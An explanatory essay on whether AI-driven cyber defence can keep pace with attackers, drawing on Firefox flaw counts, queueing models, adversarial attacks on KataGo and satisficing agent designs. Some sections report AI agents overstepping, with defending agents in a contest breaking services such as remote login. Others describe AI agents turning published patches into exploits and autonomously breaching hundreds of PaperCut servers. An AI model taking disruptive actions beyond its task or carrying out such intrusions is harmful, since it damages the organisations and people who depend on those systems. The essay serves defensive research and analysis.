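Mozilla's team reported 102 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, OpenAI reported 41 and independent researchers reported 24, according to a count of the names on Mozilla's list in Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Outsiders therefore found 39% of the flaws, compared with about 10% in April. All 41 that OpenAI reported were rated high severity. Across the whole release, 65% of the flaws had that rating, almost the same share as in the batch of 271.

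In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). It is unclear how many of these overlap with the 41, or how many were in code Mozilla had added since April. Even so, after more than half a year of intensive searching, outsiders with a different model still found dozens of serious flaws that Mozilla had not reported, which suggests that Mozilla's own *p* was some way below 1.

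Braun and Kerschbaumer, who work on Firefox's security, warn against judging security from catalogues of published flaws. Companies are not required to list the flaws they find themselves, so a company that lists fewer may be less open rather than more secure.

The American security expert Bruce Schneier accepted Mozilla's optimism conditionally, writing in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. The model assumes that they can. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an openly available AI model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

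### Thirteen firms with a better search

Data from one browser cannot show what would have happened without the new model, so Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tried to find out by comparing firms. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave 12 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. IBM joined in May. Chinese firms could not take part because Anthropic bars them from using any of its models.

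Mosk compared these 13 organisations with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He measured how disclosures changed within each group, so it did not matter that the American firms were larger and had always disclosed more flaws. The method assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. As a check, he repeated the calculation with a made-up launch date a year earlier and found no effect.

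The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their previous level. The average number of published flaws found by each firm's own security team rose from about four a month before the firms had access to 32 afterwards.

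Mosk also used a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China that were not members at the launch. The rise relative to these firms was only about 40%, and the estimate was less certain. This comparison ended in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access, so it covered only the first two months. The difference from the Chinese firms was also smaller in those months than it later became.

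These extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Relative to the 26 other firms, the fall in that share was not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because the programme included only 13 firms.

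The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without making anyone safer. If a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers exploit two, and it then publishes 200 and attackers still exploit two, the share halves but the number of exploited flaws stays the same. Roughly this happened at the Glasswing firms, which published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall, but they do rule out a doubling.

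Mosk uses "zero-day" to mean a flaw that attackers were already exploiting when it became public. If defenders were taking flaws away from attackers, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not changed either. Mosk points out that before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so a benefit could take longer to appear.

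### Why disclosures do not measure the supply

Disclosures show how many flaws a firm has found and published, but under the model this count is a poor guide to how many are left. Suppose a firm doubles its discoveries. If it goes from finding 40% of its flaws to finding 80%, the share left for attackers falls from 60% to 20%, and attackers lose two thirds of their opportunities. If it goes from 1% to 2%, the share left falls only from 99% to 98%, and attackers would hardly notice. Mosk's results are consistent with both cases.

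Firms may also have found far more flaws than they disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk's estimated increase amounts to only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. His data also do not show whether users installed the repairs.

Outside researchers provide some independent evidence. Large software firms pay them for each valid flaw, so they have a reason to stop searching code where flaws have become hard to find. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who had not worked on that code. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and they did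 not leave the profession.

This movement is better evidence of competition among researchers than of the Glasswing firms' code running out of flaws. Outsiders' reports to those firms roughly tripled in total, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Part of the decline among established researchers may also have continued a trend from 2025. The movement could still help the hospital, because software from small suppliers may now get attention from experienced researchers who used to concentrate on Microsoft or Apple.

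### An older dispute about depletion

Long before AI could find flaws, security researchers were arguing about whether the supply of them runs out. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla found no clear evidence that people reported fewer flaws in widely used programs as the programs aged. He therefore questioned whether finding and publishing flaws was worthwhile, since publication tells attackers about flaws they might never have discovered.

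In terms of the model, his argument is that a repair prevents an attack only if the attacker would have found the same flaw. The defender repairs *N* × *p* flaws, of which the attacker would have found *N* × *p*². With 100 flaws and *p* at 10%, the defender repairs ten flaws, and the attacker would have found only one of them. With *p* at 90%, the defender repairs 90, and the attacker would have found 81 of them. Rescorla's pessimism fits a large supply of flaws of which both sides have found few, while Mozilla's optimism fits a supply of which both have found nearly all. The unchanged number of exploited flaws in the Glasswing study looks more like the first situation, although attackers also leave many known flaws unused.

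Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of whether software gets better with age. They examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put great emphasis on security, and separated the flaws present at the start from those added later. The rate at which people reported the original flaws fell significantly over time, so searching did seem to use them up. But this happened slowly, with the original flaws having a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years after the study began, and 38% of all reported flaws came from later code.

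Their distinction explains why two people can disagree about whether the supply is shrinking after looking at the same list of repairs. If the total stays constant, the flaws might all be old, with no sign of running out, or they might all be new, in which case the defender has dealt with the old code and is keeping up with the programmers. The recent totals for Firefox don't separate old flaws from new ones.

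### New code, new flaws

Programmers change most software constantly, so the model needs a supply of new flaws as well. Suppose the hospital's records system gains 20 flaws a month from updates, and a monthly scan finds and removes each flaw with probability *p*. If *S* flaws remain after one scan, there are *S* + 20 before the next, which leaves (*S* + 20)(1 − *p*). The number stops changing when this equals *S*, which gives

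*S* = 20(1 − *p*)/*p*

The hospital is then left with about 20 flaws after each scan if *p* is 50%, two if it is 90%, and 0.2 if it is 99%. The supply never runs out, but it doesn't grow without limit. In this steady state the defender removes 20 flaws a month, as many as the programmers add, so better searching leaves fewer flaws behind but doesn't reduce the number the defender has to remove each month. Writing less code, or writing it more carefully, reduces both numbers.

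This calculation does not include attackers. If the agent can push *p* close enough to 1, its monthly work depends on the hospital's suppliers and not on how hard anyone tries to break in. That would support a modified form of the first view, in which the agent completes each month's changes but is never permanently done.

Scanning updates before they reach users would make this easier. Mozilla said in May that it intended to scan changes to Firefox as programmers submitted them, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. A flaw caught at that stage never reaches users. Scanning each change is also a small, finite task, which suits a satisficing agent.

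The rate of 20 a month might rise, however. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a prediction that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but might also help people design less vulnerable systems. If AI lets programmers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, the number left after each scan also rises tenfold, from two to 20. To bring it back down to two, the agent would have to improve *p* from 90% to about 99%.

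### Repairs that do not hold

The analysis so far rests on the assumption that a repair removes a flaw for good. That is reasonable for ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite them. But it did not hold for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

KataGo is a Go program that chooses its moves with the help of a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well in the ordinary sense. Its main method, the "cyclic" attack, involves ring-shaped groups of stones. The attack also worked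 against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

The obvious repair was to train KataGo on the attack. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had received such training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more systematically:

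- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the weakness.
- They trained attackers and defenders in turn, so that each new defender learned from the latest attacker.
- They replaced the neural network with one of a different design.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same cyclic trick, so the defenders had failed to stop one class of attack that they already knew about.

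Go is a severe test of the claim that weaknesses run out, because the game is finite. The standard board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, or roughly 10¹⁷². Under rules that forbid repeated positions and draws, one of the two players can always force a win from the start. Somebody could in principle calculate that player's winning strategy by working backwards, as the defender did on the map with six states, but the number of positions, though finite, is far too large to do this in practice.

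The comparison with Firefox also shows that the type of repair matters a great deal. When Mozilla froze its prototypes, the change applied to every attempt to alter them, including attempts nobody had imagined. Training gives a neural network more examples, and the defender has to hope that it generalises from them. Tseng and colleagues identify this as one of two main gaps, along with a lack of variety in training. In terms of Ashby's law, each round of training had a small *k* because it dealt with few variations beyond those it included.

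Three failed defences do not prove that every defence would fail, and the attackers could practise against the finished program. The hospital could make such practice harder by restricting who can send its agent many test files. But the result is relevant to the agent itself if it relies on a neural network to judge whether a file or log entry is suspicious. The agent could repair every flaw in the hospital's browsers and still approve a malicious file designed to fool it. Training the agent on that file might stop the same file next time but not a slightly different version.

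## Whether finding and repairing can keep pace with attack

Even if new flaws keep appearing forever, each one is dangerous only until the defender repairs it. If the hospital's agent repaired every flaw within an hour, it would never finish its work, but intruders would rarely get in. The second view would then be much weaker, unless the agent had to keep getting faster as attackers increased their efforts.

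### From a new flaw to a repaired one

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a queue. Flaws appear at random, at an average rate *γ*. The defender finds each flaw after a random delay that averages 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the discovery rate. The defender then repairs known flaws one at a time, in the order of discovery, at an average rate *μ*.

Suppose the hospital's software gains one flaw a month, its agent has a discovery rate of 2 a month, and it can repair three flaws a month. Each flaw stays hidden from the agent for half a month on average. The repair takes another third of a month, and waiting behind other flaws adds a sixth. By a standard result about queues, waiting and repair together take an average of

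1/(*μ* − *γ*) = 1/(3 − 1) = half a month

The time a flaw spends in the queue depends on the agent's spare capacity, *s* = *μ* − *γ*, and not only on how fast the agent works. If 2.5 flaws appeared each month, a flaw would spend two months in the queue, even though each repair would take no longer than before. With three or more new flaws a month, the queue would grow without limit.

Meanwhile, attackers gather around each flaw. New ones arrive independently at the immigration rate *λ*₀, and each attacker already there attracts others at the attraction rate *λ*, perhaps by selling a working method. Each attacker exploits the flaw once, at the exploit rate *θ*, and then leaves. The expected number of attackers, *n*, therefore changes at the rate

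d*n*/d*t* = *λ*₀ + (*λ* − *θ*)*n*

If the attraction rate exceeds the exploit rate, the number grows exponentially, at the rate *κ* = *λ* − *θ*. Cosandal and colleagues measure harm by the expected number of exploits before the repair. Their formula simplifies to

*θλ*₀ × [*s*² + *sδ* + *δ*² − *κ*(*s* + *δ*)] / [*sδ*(*s* − *κ*)(*δ* − *κ*)]

as long as *κ* is below both *s* and *δ*. Otherwise the expected number is infinite. The chance that a flaw is still open after *t* months eventually shrinks like exp(−*st*) or exp(−*δt*), whichever is slower, while the number of attackers grows like exp(*κt*). If the attackers grow at least as fast as that chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time push the average up without limit.

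In the hospital's case, *s* and *δ* are both 2. With an exploit rate of 1 and an immigration rate of 0.5, the results are as follows:

| Attraction rate | Growth of attackers | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 1.9 | 55 |
| 3 | 2 | Infinite |

Most of the increase comes just before the limit, so a hospital that judged its safety by last year's exploits could get little warning.

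The agent also has to divide its capacity between discovery and repair. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, if the two rates must add up to a fixed total, expected exploits are lowest when the discovery rate equals the spare repair capacity. The hospital already has this balance. If it moved one unit from repair to discovery, giving a discovery rate of 3 and a repair rate of 2, expected exploits at the lowest attraction rate in the table would rise from 0.56 to about 1.5. This is a reason to be cautious about programmes such as Glasswing, which speed up discovery but not necessarily repair.

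### What an infinite average means

The average number of exploits per flaw can be infinite even though attackers exploit each flaw only a finite number of times. In the last row of the table, the hospital takes one month on average to repair a flaw, and it repairs 59% of flaws sooner than that. About one flaw in 2,000 stays open for more than five months, by which time the expected number of exploits is about 2,750. About one in 23 million stays open for more than ten months, and the expected number is then 60 million. The rarer group adds more to the average than the more common one, and still rarer groups add even more.

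Attackers never exploit about 79% of flaws when the attraction rate is 1.5, and about 77% when it is 3. This share hardly changes even though the average number of exploits per flaw rises from 0.56 to infinity, because the extra exploits fall on flaws that attackers would probably have used anyway. Crossing the limit therefore matters less to a hospital that wants no intrusions at all than the average suggests. It matters more to a software supplier, because a flaw that stays open in its product can let attackers into thousands of customers' systems.

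No real flaw could be exploited 60 million times, because attackers or targets would run out first. The model also assumes that attacks never help the defender find the flaw. In practice, thousands of break-ins through the same flaw would lead somebody to investigate. Cosandal and colleagues checked their formula by simulating at least a million flaws for each setting. The simulations confirm the algebra but don't test these assumptions.

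The paper also examines a version in which attackers lose interest. The attraction rate starts at *λ* when the first attacker finds the flaw and then decays exponentially, and no more attackers arrive independently. Expected exploits are then finite however slowly the defender works, although a slow defender still suffers more than a fast one. Suppose the attraction rate starts at 3 and falls by 63% a month, with an exploit rate of 1. The expected number of attackers peaks after about 1.1 months, and a flaw that is never repaired is exploited 6.4 times on average after an attacker finds it. If attraction falls by only 39% a month, the average is 22.

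### When both sides get faster

AI can speed up both attack and defence, but equal gains don't always cancel out. In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, new flaws appear at a rate of 0.8, and the defender discovers each flaw at a rate of 0.25 and repairs flaws at a rate of 1. The attraction and immigration rates are both 0.4, and the exploit rate is 0.25. The average number of exploits per flaw is then 34. If AI doubles the attraction, immigration, discovery and repair rates, that average becomes infinite.

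The same formula gives the results for smaller gains:

| Rates multiplied by | Growth of attackers | Discovery rate | Spare repair capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.7 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Infinite |

At first the defender benefits, because a small increase in repair speed greatly increases its spare capacity. But attacker growth equals attraction minus a fixed exploit rate, so it nearly quadruples when attraction doubles, while the discovery rate only doubles. Discovery then becomes the bottleneck, and faster repair cannot compensate for slow discovery.

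Equal gains do not always have this effect. In the hospital example, the discovery rate of 2 and the repair rate of 3 both start above the attraction rate of 1.5. If AI multiplied all three by the same factor, discovery and repair would both stay above attraction. The defence in the paper's example fails because its discovery rate starts below the attraction rate.

The outcome also depends on which rates AI changes. Cosandal and colleagues hold the exploit rate and the arrival rate of new flaws fixed to isolate the effect of the others. If the exploit rate doubled too, expected exploits would fall from 34 to about 6.6, because attackers in the model leave after one exploit and would have less time to attract others. If every rate doubled, including the arrival of new flaws, the figure would stay at 34, but there would be twice as many flaws a month and so twice as many exploits a month.

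Attackers are unlikely to do less harm when they exploit flaws faster. An attacker with a working method can reuse it on many victims, and an AI agent can do so with very little effort. The example shows that equal gains for attackers and defenders can still change the balance between them, but it is weak evidence about which side AI will help more.

### A contest between AI agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical machines with deliberate flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the other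 machine's network address.

Teams scored up to 300 points for capturing secret files and up to 200 for keeping their own services running. Without the second score, a defender could win by switching everything off, much as the hospital's agent could by disconnecting every ward.

The 23 matches gave 46 attempts at each job:

| What counts as success | Successful attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gets into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
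| Defence: repairs at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: repairs a flaw and keeps services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: does both and keeps the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defenders did significantly better than attackers when a single repair counted as success. That advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep services available, because more than half of the teams that repaired something lost availability at some point. Some lost it because the agent made other changes, such as breaking the settings for remote login. In four of the remaining 11 cases, the opponent still got in, either before the repair or through another flaw. When defenders had to keep the opponent out as well, there was again no significant difference between defence and attack. The researchers concluded that whether defenders have the advantage depends on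 what counts as success.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that attackers and defenders were equally successful, though. Attackers succeeded 13 times, and defenders succeeded seven times on the strictest definition of a successful defence. With so few matches, the results are compatible with anything from a lead of almost 30 percentage points for the attackers to a slight lead for the defenders.

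The strictest definition is a strange one for a satisficer because, under it, a defence fails if the agent repaired nothing, even if nobody got in. In one match, neither defending agent found a flaw, neither attacking agent broke in, and both teams kept all their availability points. A hospital would be satisfied with that result. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, so 72% of the defences had no intrusion. But many of these defences succeeded because the attackers were weak, and they might have failed against a stronger model or in a longer match.

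Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Availability decided most of the 11 wins, and only three came from capturing files. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. The test used 2025 agents working for a quarter of an hour, so it is a poor guide to how the more capable agents of late 2026 would perform. It is better evidence that an agent told to repair flaws quickly needs a separate limit on how much disruption it may cause.

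Other tests include no active defenders. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that Mythos Preview could complete attacks on the institute's simulated networks, where nobody was present to notice the intruder, reset a stolen password or disconnect a machine. The result shows that the model can carry out a long chain of steps, but the test did not measure how often it would succeed against a defender who interrupts the chain.

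### The PaperCut campaign

Most organisations depend on a supplier to find a flaw and publish a repair, which they then have to install. Installing it late gives more attackers time to target the flaw, and the repair itself may help them by revealing where the flaw is.

The expected number of exploits can grow faster than the delay. In the hospital's example with an attraction rate of 1.5, it is about 0.3 for a flaw that stays open for exactly one month and about 8.8 for one that stays open for four months, which is about 30 times as high.

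On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, which makes print management software, warned that attackers were breaking into its customers' print servers. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) describes how they combined two previously unknown flaws. One let an outsider change the server's settings without logging in, and the other let the outsider use those settings to run programs on it. A university customer's security team and forensic investigators helped PaperCut reproduce the attack. The break-ins therefore helped the defenders find the flaws, contrary to the queue model's assumption.

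According to the security bulletin from PaperCut (2026), the first emergency repair came out at 2:10 the next morning, Australian time. A second repair followed that evening and a third on 1 September, each adding protection.

A different attacker, apparently Russian-speaking, started work on 31 August. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, reconstructs the attack in *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG MF*. The attacker downloaded PaperCut's warning and the repaired and unrepaired versions of the software, then compared the two versions to locate the flaws. AI agents developed and tested an attack, and broke into a real victim's server less than four hours after the attacker set up an empty workspace. Ament and colleagues had already demonstrated the same technique on Firefox's repairs.

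The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of the following day, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, including 204 in education and eight in health or social care. GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*) that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously, with only a handful of apparent human interruptions.

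The first repair had been available for more than four and a half days when the main campaign began. GreyNoise does not report how many of the 440 victims had installed a repair, so we cannot conclude that they were simply late. Some may have installed the first or second repair and still been vulnerable, because researchers had found ways around the early repairs. PaperCut published the third, which blocked further methods already in use, only about eight minutes before the main campaign began.

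Many customers had no repair to install. Help Net Security reports that 47% of about 2,500 installations tracked by the security company Huntress ran version 23 or older, for which PaperCut issued no repair. Their owners had to upgrade to a newer version first. An agent with the task "install every available repair" would have found none for version 23 and stopped, leaving the server open to attack. An agent that stopped after installing the first repair might have left the server almost as exposed. Both agents would have completed their lists without achieving what the hospital wants, which is to keep every attacker out.

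Installing quickly also caused disruption, because the emergency repairs broke one way of logging in and some systems for looking up users' card numbers. The fully tested versions came out only on 10 September, so an organisation that waited for them would have been exposed throughout the main campaign. A cautious hospital might still have been right to accept the disruption, because it could repair a broken login but might not be able to undo the harm from stolen passwords.

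Restricting access to the print server would have avoided much of this dilemma. From the start, PaperCut urged customers to let only trusted network addresses reach it, which would protect even unrepaired servers. In at least one case, a filter in front of the server stopped the attacker. PaperCut reported on 10 September that new break-ins had slowed considerably and that most customers had either restricted access or installed a repair. Attackers were still targeting the remaining exposed servers, using more sophisticated methods than in the first days.

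A break-in did not always give the attacker the whole network either. The agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 installations and deeper system secrets from 147. They obtained domain administrator access, which gives control over an organisation's entire Windows network, at only 12 organisations. The defences may partly explain this low number, but GreyNoise notes that the attacker did not follow up on every break-in immediately. The agents' fastest time to domain administrator access was five minutes, which leaves a person little time to respond to an alarm.

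Fast installation would not have stopped the first break-ins, because they came before any repair existed. This is common among the flaws that attackers use. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* cites a finding by the security company VulnCheck that 28.96% of the known exploited flaws of 2025 were exploited on or before the day each flaw was published. Even a customer that installs every repair immediately can be too late for those flaws.

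### What steady effort requires

The hospital's agent can keep harm constant with the same capacity every year if the supply of new flaws and the attackers' rates stay constant, though its work never finishes. If the attackers' rates rise, the same capacity is eventually not enough. For example, if the attraction rate rises by 10% a year from 1.5 and nothing else changes, expected exploits per flaw go from 0.56 to 2.3 after five years and 91 after seven, and become infinite in the eighth.

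However, greater capacity doesn't have to mean more effort. If better tools let the agent find and repair flaws 10% faster each year, it can stay ahead in this example with the same 400 hours of computing time. The second view depends on whether defenders' tools improve at least as fast as attackers', and whether the people who approve and install repairs can keep up with the tools.

The hospital's standard of a 95% chance of no intrusion in a year demands much more speed than a finite average does. With one new flaw a month, attackers may exploit only about 0.4% of flaws. If *r* is both the discovery rate and the spare repair capacity, and the agent works quickly, the chance that attackers exploit a flaw is approximately

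3*λ*₀*θ*/*r*²

With the earlier rates, *r* has to be about 19 a month, so the agent must average about a day and a half to find a flaw and the same to repair it. At that speed attackers have little time to attract others, so the attraction rate hardly matters. If four times as many attackers arrive independently, the agent only has to double its speed.

This favourable relationship depends on attackers needing an average of a month to exploit a flaw. If they can exploit it immediately, the chance is about 2*λ*₀/*r*, and the agent has only about three hours for discovery and three for repair. If the number of attackers then doubles, the agent must work twice as fast, which is similar to Anderson's comparison of hours. The PaperCut attacker, who went from an empty workspace to a first victim in less than four hours, was much closer to immediate exploitation than to the one-month average.

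Few hospitals could repair every flaw in three hours without breaking something. They can more easily reduce the number of attackers who can reach a flaw. If attackers exploit flaws immediately, a firewall that keeps out 99% of them lowers the risk as much as repairing flaws a hundred times as fast, and it does so even before anyone has discovered the flaw. The agent then needs only steady effort to keep the firewall's rules correct and the repairs up to date. A firewall can protect a print server this way because only staff need to reach it. The website where patients book appointments has to stay open to strangers, so the agent would have to repair its flaws faster as the number of attackers grows.

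## What a defender loses by limiting its search

The hospital might want to limit how hard its agent searches for defences, because a harder search is more likely to find a plan that locks doctors out of their records. Attackers such as the one behind the PaperCut campaign don't limit their searches this way. A limit that makes little difference in a quiet year could therefore leave the hospital much less protected against an opponent who keeps optimizing. How much protection it loses depends on how the designer limits the agent.

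### Taking any plan above the threshold

An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of no intrusion loses no ability to defend, because it may use any plan that works, including extreme ones. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues on the SatisfIA research project note that such an agent may still maximise its score.

Stronger attackers make the agent more likely to choose an extreme plan. Suppose that in a quiet year 1,000 plans meet the standard, and ten of them do so by disconnecting every ward. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it happens to find, it has a 1% chance of disconnecting the wards. The next year, better attackers defeat 900 of the moderate plans. The ten extreme plans still work, because a disconnected ward is hard to break into, and only 100 acceptable plans are left. The agent now has a 10% chance of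 disconnecting the wards, although its standard hasn't changed.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 to limit the search itself. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what competent security staff do. It ranks those actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, with the same relative odds as in the source.

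Suppose the hospital's staff might write any of 10,000 plans, all equally likely. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. One plan would also cut doctors off from their records, but it ranks first because the score counts only intrusions. The quantilizer chooses this plan one time in 100, compared with one time in 10,000 for the staff.

That is as bad as it can get. If the source takes an action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, because it spreads the source's odds over a fraction *q* of the actions. Multiplying by the harm from each action and adding up gives

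expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the source) / *q*

With *q* at 10%, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times the staff's, and with *q* at 1% it is at most 100 times. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. The designer needs to know only that the source seldom takes harmful actions, not which ones are harmful.

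The guarantee covers hidden harm, which the score leaves out, and assumes that hidden effects are never good. That assumption matters in a hospital. Suppose half the staff's plans include a phone call to each ward before a shutdown, which has a hidden benefit of 10, and the other half skip the call and do hidden harm of 10. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the plans without calls score better because they are faster, a quantilizer with *q* at 50% picks only from those and always does harm of 10.

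Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. If hidden benefits have a known maximum, a weaker version holds. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the source has any guarantee. If the harm has a known maximum but the benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the source or maximising the score. A hospital that could cap the damage by other means, such as denying the agent access to drug pumps, might therefore have less reason to use a quantilizer.

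### When ordinary defences stop working

The limit on harm doesn't reveal whether the chosen plan will keep attackers out. The following derivation, which is an illustration and not a published result, estimates that from the definition. Let *f* be the share of the source's actions that would be an adequate defence, and suppose these rank highest. If *f* is at least *q*, the agent picks only from adequate defences. Otherwise, they make up a share *f*/*q* of the actions it picks from, so

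chance of success = the smaller of 1 and *f*/*q*

Suppose 200 of the staff's 10,000 plans would keep attackers out, so *f* is 2%. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer always succeeds. Attackers then learn to beat all but ten of those plans, which reduces *f* to 0.1% and the chance of success to 10%. The hospital can restore the chance of success to 100% by lowering *q* to 0.1%, but the limit on harm rises from 100 times the staff's level to 1,000 times. The plan that locks doctors out is one of the ten that still work, so the agent now chooses it one time in ten.

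| Adequate share of ordinary actions | Success with *q* = 10% | Success with *q* = 1% | Success with *q* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Limit on harm, compared with the source** | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

To meet the hospital's 95% standard, *q* can be no more than about *f*, so every tenfold fall in *f* raises the limit on harm tenfold. This supports the view that attackers set the amount of work, although here a fall in *f* means more risk to the hospital as well as more hours of work. If the agent draws plans from the source one at a time, it needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one adequate plan when *f* is 0.1%, compared with about 150 when *f* is 2%.

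The limit is an upper bound, so the actual risk can be lower. If the staff would never do anything dangerous, neither would the agent, whatever the value of *q*. The formula for success gives the best case, and the agent succeeds less often than *f*/*q* if the score sometimes ranks useless plans above good ones.

Attackers can reduce *f* without any new technology, because ordinary defences are the ones they know best. Hospitals buy similar products and follow similar manuals, so criminals can practise against them. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. Records of past security work are an obvious source, but attackers have had time to study the defences in them.

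If *f* reaches zero, no value of *q* helps. A maximiser might invent a defence that nobody has used before, while a quantilizer can choose only plans that its source would sometimes produce. The hospital could add plans from specialist firms to the source, but it would then have to trust those firms' plans as much as its own staff's.

### Many decisions in a row

MIRI's summary also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which is a serious problem for an agent that defends a network every day. Suppose the agent quantilizes once a month, with *q* at 10%. If each month's harm depends only on that month's action, the year's total harm is at most ten times what the staff would cause. But some harm requires a particular sequence of actions, such as weakening one backup each month until none works. The agent can be up to ten times as likely as the staff to take each step, and so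 up to 10¹² times as likely to complete a sequence of twelve.

Limiting the search also makes the defence less likely to succeed. If the agent has a 90% chance of choosing an adequate defence each month, and any inadequate choice lets an intruder in, its chance of a year without an intrusion is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

The hospital could instead have the agent choose one plan for the whole year, which would bring the limit on harm back to ten times. The plan would have to include responses to attacks that might happen in November, and the staff would have to be able to write such plans.

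### Agents that aim for a target

Heitzig and his colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent tries to hit a target instead of scoring as high as possible. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this target an aspiration in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. An aspiration can be a single number or a range of acceptable values for several quantities at once.

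With a single number, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest and lowest expected totals that it could still achieve from each state and after each action.
2. It gives each possible action a target as close to the current one as that action allows.
3. It selects one action with a target at or below the current one and another with a target at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the current target.
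4. Once it sees the resulting state, it sets a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals achievable from there.

Suppose the hospital's target is a 95% chance of a clean year. If the agent installs updates today, tomorrow is equally likely to be quiet or to bring an alarm. After a quiet day, the agent's later choices can produce anywhere from a 90% to a 100% chance of a clean year, and after an alarm, anywhere from 80% to 95%. Installing updates therefore allows an average chance of anywhere from 85% to 97.5%. The target is four fifths of the way up that range, so tomorrow's target is four fifths of the way up whichever range then applies. That is 98% after a quiet day and 92% after an alarm, which average to the original 95%.

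If the only plans available gave a 90% and a 99% chance of no intrusion, a defender with an exact target of 95% would choose the weaker plan 44% of the time to bring the average down. The hospital could avoid this by setting a range, such as at least a 95% chance of no intrusion and at most a 1% chance that any ward loses access to its records. With Dima and colleagues' method, it can set both requirements without deciding how much one is worth in terms of the other. If any combination of plans meets both, the agent can meet them too.

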